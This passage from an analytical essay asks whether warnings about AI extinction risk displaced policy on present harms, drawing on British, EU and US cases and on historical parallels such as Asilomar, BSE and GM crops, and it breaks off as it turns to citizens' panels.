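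Some critics of the extinction warnings had places at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which all study AI's social effects, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. But the organisers had room for only about 100 participants. UKTN counted 40 companies and trade bodies on the list, half of them headquartered in the United States. Kate Bell of the TUC said the government had denied unions and wider civil society "proper representation".

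Discussions at the summit were broader than its official focus. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables held on the first day. Three covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The group on loss of control concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could rule one out for future models. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a fourth, on AI's effects on society, and her summary described known risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It also urged governments to involve ordinary citizens, as some have since done through citizens' panels. The other four discussed what companies, governments and scientists should do.

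In its report to the UK Parliament, the government called misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and mentioned disinformation and inequality as wider issues summit participants had discussed. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly concluded that the summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront, but considered it a substantive contribution to global governance.

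None of this shows that Britain did less about present harms, since a two-day meeting can have a narrow subject without harming other work. A week before the summit, the Online Safety Act became law and made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The organisers had assigned bias and automation to domestic work, so their defence depends on whether that work was going ahead.

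### The Lords' warning about distraction

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety". It considered concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and wrote that these "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

Their evidence includes a change in who advised the government. In July 2023 ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had promoted the use of AI in business and society, and in September they disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Also in September, the government's newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce announced a board drawn from AI research and national security. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists seven members, including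 Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. None of the seven was mainly a researcher on AI's social effects.

The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, told the committee that the government had closed the older bodies to be more agile, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. Other witnesses disagreed about how much had changed. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had sat on the AI Council, said the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, thought its work remained balanced even though its rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the taskforce, wanted to deal with urgent threats to national security before turning to AI's opportunities.

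The committee also collected figures on money and staff. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) gives the number of researchers it had recruited.

| | AI Safety Institute | Work on bias and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About £400 million to the end of the decade | £400,000 for the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce bias |
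| Staff | 23 technical researchers by February 2024, with plans for 50–60 in total | 23 people in central teams supporting all regulators |
| Specialist regulator | Not applicable | No AI governance specialists or data scientists at the Equality and Human Rights Commission |

The thousand-to-one ratio between the two budgets is misleading. The £400 million covers several years and pays for expensive equipment. Capital spending made up about 87% of the institute's £35.5 million budget for 2023–24. The £400,000 was for a single competition. Other regulators were much better staffed than the equality commission. For example, the media regulator Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts, and the Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists.

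The delays are better evidence of neglect. In March 2023 the government promised to set up central teams to help regulators apply the white paper, but regulators who gave evidence that November didn't seem to know what was happening with the teams. In the meantime the government had organised the summit and built up its taskforce. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that the slow progress "reflects prioritisation choices". The equality commission said it wanted data scientists but had little money to hire them.

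This is the best evidence for crowding out in any of the three places, because the work that fell behind was the work that the summit's organisers had assigned to deal with bias. The evidence is still incomplete, because the committee did not show that ministers would have staffed the central teams sooner without the summit, and the equality commission had been short of money long before ChatGPT. Records of which civil servants moved to the summit, and what they had worked on before, would be more conclusive.

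The committee also agrees only partly with critics who want governments to focus on present harms. Its members mainly wanted more support for British AI companies, computing power and skills. They asked for faster action on child abuse images, disinformation and discrimination, but they also recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

### From AI safety to AI security

When Sunak's government launched the institute, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to study dangers ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for the institute's first tests of AI models, including effects on society such as privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Early in 2024, the institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist,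 to lead that work.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

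Kyle was only partly right about the institute's history. Bias had never been its main subject, but it was part of the founding plan. Several organisations objected to the change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact found the renaming "disappointing". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) describes the change as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

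Concern about existential risk probably wasn't why the institute dropped bias from its remit. Kyle set up a team there to study criminal misuse of AI, including child sexual abuse images, so the institute replaced one present harm with another. It also kept extreme risks in its remit, and Kyle cited a scientific report, led by Bengio and commissioned by the British government at Bletchley, on the possibility that danger could come from AI models themselves.

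Security and economic growth are more likely reasons for the change. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government had announced an agreement with Anthropic at the same time, and that Kyle hoped similar agreements with other AI companies would raise productivity. Three days earlier, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. AISI has not dropped social effects completely. In May 2026 it announced work with Microsoft that included research on "societal resilience".

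### Two kinds of duty in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about present harms. Before proposing it in 2021, the European Commission consulted 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

Lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, while negotiating the final text of the EU AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include loss of control. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for such rules since 2021. Bengio and Schaake later each chaired one of the groups that wrote a code of practice for these developers.

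The EU AI Act contradicts a simple version of the claim that attention to extreme risks crowds out present problems, because legislators added rules on extreme risks without removing the duties for high-risk systems. In 2023 the rules on extreme risks were more contested than those duties. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate their own general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

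The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), it delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place.

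When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave practical and economic reasons: the technical standards that companies needed were late, many countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the law, and European firms needed simpler rules. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. Late standards and business pressure are enough to explain the delay, so the result alone does not show that warnings of extinction led the Commission to put extreme risks first.

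The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It followed an outcry that January over people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children. European lawmakers could therefore act quickly on a present harm that few businesses will defend in public. They postponed rules on another present harm, which comes from software that many businesses use to sort job applicants.

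### Laws and bills in the United States

President Biden addressed both kinds of risk in an executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and required federal agencies to act on discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Both sets of measures were therefore adopted and revoked together, whereas crowding out would have meant one growing at the other's expense.

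The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, deals only with a present harm. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Teenage victims of deepfakes campaigned for it, as did legal specialists such as Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, who had long wanted such a federal crime. But Franks objected that people could abuse the removal rule to censor legal material.

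California's lawmakers have passed bills on both catastrophic and present risks from AI. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm co-sponsored it, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". In the weeks before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills, many on present harms such as deepfakes.

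After the veto, Newsom sought advice from the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. Their report influenced SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophe and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

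Two weeks later, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, the kind people use for friendship or emotional support. Companies must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The bill's best-known supporter was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, also backed it.

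Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, on the same day he signed the milder SB 243. Technology companies had lobbied hard against AB 1064. California had just passed a law on frontier models, but Newsom's stated objection to AB 1064 was that it might in effect ban chatbots for minors.

Members of Congress have recently concentrated on extreme risks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make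 developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people, which could help victims of incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards for developers.

Employees of AI companies had called in July for a way to slow development, and one of the draft bills would create a power to do so. The similarity does not prove that the employees influenced the draft. If Congress spends 2027 on these bills and drops work on hiring software or fraud, that will be a clearer case of crowding out than any so far.

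### Who pays for policy staff

Some critics think extreme risks gained attention in Washington because of who pays the advisers. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon (2023) of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of research on existential risk from AI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and rules that suited the leading companies.

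Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not exist to promote any particular policy, and Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation. Outside money for congressional staff is not unusual, since scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. But a programme can influence policy without giving instructions, by choosing people who already find a subject important.

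Congress's record does not suggest that the fellows displaced work on present harms. In the three years after Bordelon's article, Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes but none of the major proposals on frontier models. The fellows may have influenced hearings or the drafting of bills, which a list of enacted laws would not show. Their funders also face powerful competition. In 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they regard as excessive AI regulation.

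### Crowding out and its rivals

The table sorts the cases by how well they fit crowding out, and names the experts with the clearest public role in each.

| Case | Main risks addressed | Experts on record | Fit with crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and the British institute, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Company heads, Bengio, Christiano, security officials | Partly fits, because support for regulators fell behind |
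| British renaming, 2025 | Security, crime and loss of control | Hogarth, and Bengio through his report | Neither, because bias lost out to security and growth |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Both kinds | The Commission's 52 experts, with Bengio and Schaake on the later code | Contradicts |
| EU amendment, 2026 | Delays high-risk duties and bans nudification apps | Company heads, who asked for a delay | Neither, despite a similar result |
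| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Sexual deepfakes | Franks and other specialists in online abuse | Contradicts |
| SB 53 and SB 243, 2025 | Catastrophe (SB 53) and harm from chatbots (SB 243) | Li, Chayes and Cuéllar (SB 53), Halpern (SB 243) | Contradict |
| Bills in Congress, December 2026 | Mostly extreme risks | No clear link to particular experts | Too early to tell |

Lobbying explains several failures to regulate AI better than distraction by extinction warnings does. Rules for frontier models and rules for biased software have both tended to be hard to pass when they would cost companies a lot. That is closer to what we would expect if business opposition were the main obstacle. If extinction warnings were the main obstacle, governments should find frontier models easier to regulate than biased software. Newsom vetoed a strict bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 and a strict bill on children's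 chatbots in 2025, but signed milder versions of both.

Economic competition has a similar effect. European leaders worry about falling behind the United States, British ministers want investment from AI companies, and Trump argues that slowing down would help China. These are arguments against both duties on high-risk systems and limits on frontier models. They also help explain why Britain dropped bias from its institute's work even without a new warning about extinction.

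Political division matters most in Congress, but it does not block everything. Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Members find it much harder to agree on rules for how companies build AI or use it to make decisions about people. Most Americans say they want more regulation, so public distraction is unlikely to explain the deadlock.

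These explanations and distraction can both be true. If Hanna and Bender are right about the companies' motives, the warnings were a form of lobbying. The British record is compatible with that, because the company heads met Sunak shortly before he announced the summit. But the summit's proposed safety tests covered the same companies' products, and a government that took those tests seriously could have gained more power over the companies.

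## Earlier technologies where experts defined the risk

It is too early to know which AI risks specialists have overlooked, but historians have had decades to study disputes over genetic engineering, nuclear fallout, mad cow disease and genetically modified (GM) crops. In most of these cases, problems went unaddressed because scientists or officials asked too narrow a question, not because the public trusted them too much. Britain's response to mad cow disease comes closer to supporting the claim that trust in experts leads to neglect, because ministers used expert opinion to reassure people about a danger that turned out to be real. Relying on specialists has also worked very well, most clearly in protecting the ozone layer.

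### Scientists write their own rules at Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, phoned to warn him against putting such a virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg later postponed the experiment. By 1974 researchers could join DNA from very different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to pause the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and researchers complied.

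In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment, using secure laboratories and organisms that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

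The meeting dealt almost entirely with laboratory accidents. Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut describe its omissions in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, as does the historian Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

| Subject | Why the meeting left it out | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A new treaty seemed to have dealt with them | The Soviet Union developed them in secret, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved |
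| Altering human genes | Berg considered it far off | In 2018 a Chinese scientist edited embryos that became babies |
| Releasing GM organisms, such as crops | Participants felt unable to assess the risks reliably | Boycotts, lawsuits and trade disputes over GM crops |
| Patents and profit | Few people knew that anyone had applied for a patent | The patent helped to launch the biotechnology industry |

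A few weeks before the meeting, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on a key technique. He had not invented it and did not stand to gain, but he kept quiet. South Seattle Emerald (2025) explains that if the patent application had become public, the researchers would have seemed to want safety rules mainly so that they could end the pause and profit, and the meeting would probably not have gone ahead.

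The guest list was narrow too. Harold Green, a lawyer, recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five nonscientists invited to take part. Most participants were American, a few were European, and none came from the developing world. Sixteen journalists attended to report on the meeting, according to another article by Cobb, *Money and murder* (2025). Alexander Capron, another lawyer who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but that most people there were more excited about continuing the research.

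### Responsibility or self-interest?

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, defended the narrow agenda. He wrote that the three-day meeting had to focus on whether the planned experiments were dangerous because that was the immediate question, and that scientists could deal with other issues as they became "imminent and estimable". He thought the scientists had gained the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work, at some personal sacrifice, and by letting reporters watch them argue. In the 30 years since, researchers had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, similarly call Asilomar a "remarkable success story" that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

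The safety record is impressive, but it cannot show that the precautions prevented any disasters. Berg himself concluded that the scientists who had seen no danger were right.

Critics think the agenda served the scientists. According to *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), David Baltimore, one of the organisers, described the meeting the year before it took place as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that would restrict researchers too much. The historian Susan Wright told Biosafety Now that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls that the NIH had already chosen. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut argue that scientists reduced the question to the risks they knew best and then expected everyone else to accept their account of what was at stake.

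Berg's defence justifies some omissions better than others. Nobody in 1975 could edit the genes of a human embryo, and rules written then might have been useless by the time somebody could. But the patent application already existed. The participants' uncertainty about GM organisms in the wild was also a reason to involve ecologists and farmers, who might have known more.

People outside science soon intervened, so excessive public trust did not cause these gaps. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private. Fredrickson, a former NIH director, describes half a decade of hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts in court to stop the research.

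The most thorough local response came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor held a public hearing. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn and questioned scientists about their plans. In February 1977 the city adopted rules that went beyond the federal requirements, including a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on historical precedents for governing AI, credits this process with building the trust that helped make Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of the companies anyway, but the strict local rules evidently did not drive them away.

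In January 2025 Hurlbut argued in the journal *Science* that self-regulation of this kind may secure public acquiescence for a while but ultimately breeds "reactive distrust". The long conflict over GM crops, which raised many of the questions that Asilomar had excluded, fits his argument. Medicines fit it less well, since countries that restrict GM food accept GM insulin, which comes from the same technique and the same scientific community. Regardless of how scientists acted at Asilomar in 1975, people may accept a risk for a medicine they need but not for a cheaper crop.

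For the fiftieth anniversary, organisers invited 300 people to Asilomar, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of indigenous groups. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that biological weapons were on the agenda this time. The broader meeting reached less agreement, and each of its 27 "entreaties" needed support from only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 made commitments that a regulator could turn into rules, whereas the entreaties are mostly requests for other people to act.

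### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and rain washed some of the fallout onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The following month, officials found lamb there with 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, 50% above the level that required action. On 20 June the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, and Scotland soon had similar restrictions. The restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. The ban was supposed to last three weeks, but restrictions remained on some Cumbrian farms until 2012.

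The sociologist Brian Wynne made the case famous in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Government scientists had expected the caesium to bind to the soil, as it does in clay, and stay out of plants. But in the acidic, peaty soil of the hills, it kept passing into the grass and then into the sheep. The scientists also set up a field trial with sheep in fenced plots. Farmers warned them that hill sheep normally roam over open land, so penned sheep would be a poor guide to the flocks on the hills. The scientists ignored this advice, according to *Woolly thinking in the field*, a summary of the case in Times Higher Education.

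Farmers lost trust in the officials partly because the officials had sounded so certain. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a farmers' union representative who welcomed a rare admission of ignorance: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" Some farmers also suspected that part of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site and that officials did not want to say so.

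Wynne concluded that whether people accept scientific advice depends on how far they trust the institutions giving it, and that this trust depends on their social relationships and identities. The reviewer in Times Higher Education doubted that identity explained the dispute. A simpler explanation is that officials told farmers to expect three weeks of restrictions and were badly wrong.

The farmers had to obey the ban whether or not they trusted the experts behind it, and they spotted the flaw in the trial before the scientists did, so trusting experts did not lead them to neglect anything. Things went wrong because specialists in radioactivity made confident judgements about hill farming, which they did not understand. They were more reliable on their own subject. Their measurements were the only way to know that the meat was contaminated, and shoppers who relied on the ban to keep it off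 the market had no better option.

### Reassurance about mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986. According to a speech in Hansard (2001), the official report of parliamentary debates, ministers knew by February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a possible danger to people, but they did not tell the public about those concerns.

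In 1989 a committee of scientists judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance, telling people that beef was safe without explaining that the disease might spread to humans, as The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that it probably had spread, causing a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness. By October 2000, The Telegraph put the toll at 80 deaths and the cost to taxpayers at more than £5 billion.

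That month the BSE Inquiry (2000), an official inquiry led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, published its findings in 16 volumes. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, so they followed "an approach whose object was sedation". The inquiry concluded that when the truth came out, the public "felt that they had been betrayed" and stopped believing government statements about risk. It recommended that governments take reasonable precautions even against unlikely dangers and be open about what they do not know.

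Among these cases, BSE best supports the deference claim. People who believed the ministers had less reason to stop eating beef or to demand stricter controls in slaughterhouses. But ministers had left out the warning that came with the scientists' opinion, so the public was not relying on what scientists actually thought. Decision-makers had also heard only what they wanted to hear from their own experts, according to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*. Officials' distrust of the public did at least as much damage as public deference did. *Whitehall condemned over BSE*, a press report on the inquiry, says the obsession with preventing panic caused long delays in protecting consumers.

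Conflicting interests also played some part. The same ministry was responsible for both the beef industry and food safety, which gave it a reason to hope that the risk was small, though the inquiry found no deliberate attempt to protect farmers at consumers' expense. In 2000 the government moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, whose chairman promised in Just Food that "never again will vital information on food safety risks be withheld".

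### What the public asked about GM crops

In 2003, with memories of BSE still fresh, the British government had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. It commissioned a scientific review led by its chief scientific adviser, David King, and a separate study of costs and benefits. It also paid for a national debate called GM Nation?, run by an independent board. Coghlan reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that at least 8,000 people attended more than 600 meetings and 1,200 sent letters. The organisers had first held workshops in which mostly ordinary people chose the questions. The Open University considers this a sensible approach but says the debate was rushed and came too late.

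King's review examined whether GM food was safe to eat and how the crops would affect the countryside. It found little risk to human health from the GM food then on sale and identified harm to farmland wildlife as a greater concern. People at the debates asked about safety too, but FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) notes that their unease went beyond the technology itself. Feeding trials could not have answered their doubts about whether the government would listen or their distrust of the multinational companies that would profit.

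Attitudes also hardened as people learned more, according to *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* in Times Higher Education. The deficit model predicts the opposite, yet many AI researchers now seem to apply it to public doubts about AI.

The meetings probably exaggerated the hostility, because people with strong opinions were more likely to attend. A team evaluating the debate commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, and FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that 36% opposed GM food overall. Other answers, published in Ipsos' *GM Food*, were closer to the debate's findings. Some 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, and 79% wanted organisations independent of government to regulate GM food. But 56% thought GM crops could help people in developing countries.

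In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize, with conditions, after field trials suggested that growing it was better for wildlife than growing ordinary maize. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. The decision had depended on wildlife, which scientists could measure. The government had also asked people what worried them, but its approval process dealt with only some of their answers and had no obvious place for corporate power or public mistrust. This omission can't be blamed on the public trusting experts too much.

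### When listening to scientists worked

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Hardly anyone outside their field could check the chemistry, and manufacturers disputed it. Many Americans nevertheless gave up aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

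People deferred to these scientists and did more about the problem as a result. The scientists had warned of a danger instead of playing it down, and they did not work for the companies that made CFCs. Other researchers could test the prediction by measuring the ozone, and industry could develop substitutes. Diplomats, not scientists, negotiated how fast each country had to act and who would pay, and poorer countries received more time and money.

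Some institutions followed scientists' judgement of the polygraph, or lie detector, and others did not. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how an American court ruled in the 1920s that scientific evidence must rest on methods that scientists generally accept. The polygraph did not meet that standard, so courts have mostly excluded it from trials. Employers gave scientists' views less weight, and by 1983 organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year, mainly to job applicants.

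The essay compares the polygraph with facial recognition, an AI technology that already causes harm. US government scientists tested nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms and found large differences in accuracy between groups. False matches were a hundred times more common for black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe. Police forces bought such software anyway, and some arrested black men for crimes they had not committed. This harm persisted because institutions listened too little to specialists.

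### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, held an AI conference at Asilomar in 2017 and published 23 voluntary principles for AI development. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the conference repeated the main fault of the 1975 meeting by letting invited specialists set the agenda. They quote an earlier description of the public's role in the Asilomar story as "one of dependence", in which people learn from scientists when they need to worry. This description is very close to the deference claim. It fits the story admirers of Asilomar tell better than it fits what happened, since the residents of Cambridge did not wait for scientists to tell them to worry.

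Blue and Hogan also see two differences between the meetings. Publicly funded scientists led the one in 1975, while people and institutions with a financial interest in AI led the one in 2017. The biologists concentrated on hazards they understood, while the AI conference focused on existential risk even though researchers had already documented surveillance, discrimination and other harms. This second contrast is too sharp, because only one of the three groups of AI principles covers long-term issues, and the conference also discussed how people would earn a living as machines took over jobs. Still, critics accuse the biologists of leaving out distant dangers and the AI specialists of dwelling on them, so experts who set the agenda do not always favour the same kind of risk.

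Cobb concludes from the 1975 and 2025 meetings that societies must debate a technology before it is commercialized. He thinks this moment has passed for AI, so little can be done until the damage becomes overwhelming. The ozone case suggests that he is too pessimistic, because governments restricted CFCs when they were already a large and profitable business. The European Union has also banned some uses of AI that companies were already selling.

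The comparison with BSE fails in an important way, because British ministers told people not to worry, whereas leading AI developers warn about their own product. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI laboratory to call explicitly for a mechanism to pause development worldwide. Anthropic said that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In their July letter, laboratory employees asked for something similar. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories did not want a pause yet, but wanted one to be possible later.

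In this respect the developers are more like the scientists at Asilomar, but their warnings have not earned them the same trust. In September 2026, three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The companies' financial interests may explain this. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work where economic self-interest was involved, and in 2008 he wrote, in a passage that Blue and Hogan quote, that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". He had kept the patent application quiet in 1975 so that nobody would think the scientists were after money. AI companies cannot hide their financial interests, and people can take those interests into account when they hear the companies' warnings.

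## Trials of public participation in AI decisions

Since 2023, governments, universities and AI companies have asked groups of ordinary people what should happen with AI, usually after giving them some evidence and time to consider it. Participants have mostly made recommendations about work, education, deepfakes and how chatbots should behave, and hardly any about extinction. But organisers often chose the subject beforehand, and none of the trials described here asked people to weigh existential risk against present harms. Participants also tended to view AI more favourably by the end.

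The trials included citizens' panels, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. In a panel or assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a larger sample of people, who then discuss briefing material in small groups and question specialists before being surveyed again. Participants do not have to agree, because the poll measures how their opinions change.

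### The case for a larger public role

Ranking risks depends partly on value judgements, on which computer scientists have no special authority. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, the blogger Xiyue (2026) considers citizens' assemblies "exceptionally well suited" to such judgements. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while discussing who should bear the burden.

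People affected by a technology may also know things that specialists do not, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, argue that people harmed by AI systems are well placed to recognise the harm. This is a reason to recruit them deliberately, because a random draw may miss them. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about one member on a randomly drawn panel of 60.

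The third argument, based on consent, is that if a decision puts everyone at risk, everyone should have some say in it, or at least accept how it was made. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process. In Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, supporters of deliberation add that AI companies may overlook ordinary people's ethical concerns in pursuing profit. A 2023 essay in Fortune proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. Such bodies could make decisions fairer, but it is hard to see how 60 people, or even a thousand, could consent on behalf of everyone else.

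### The case against

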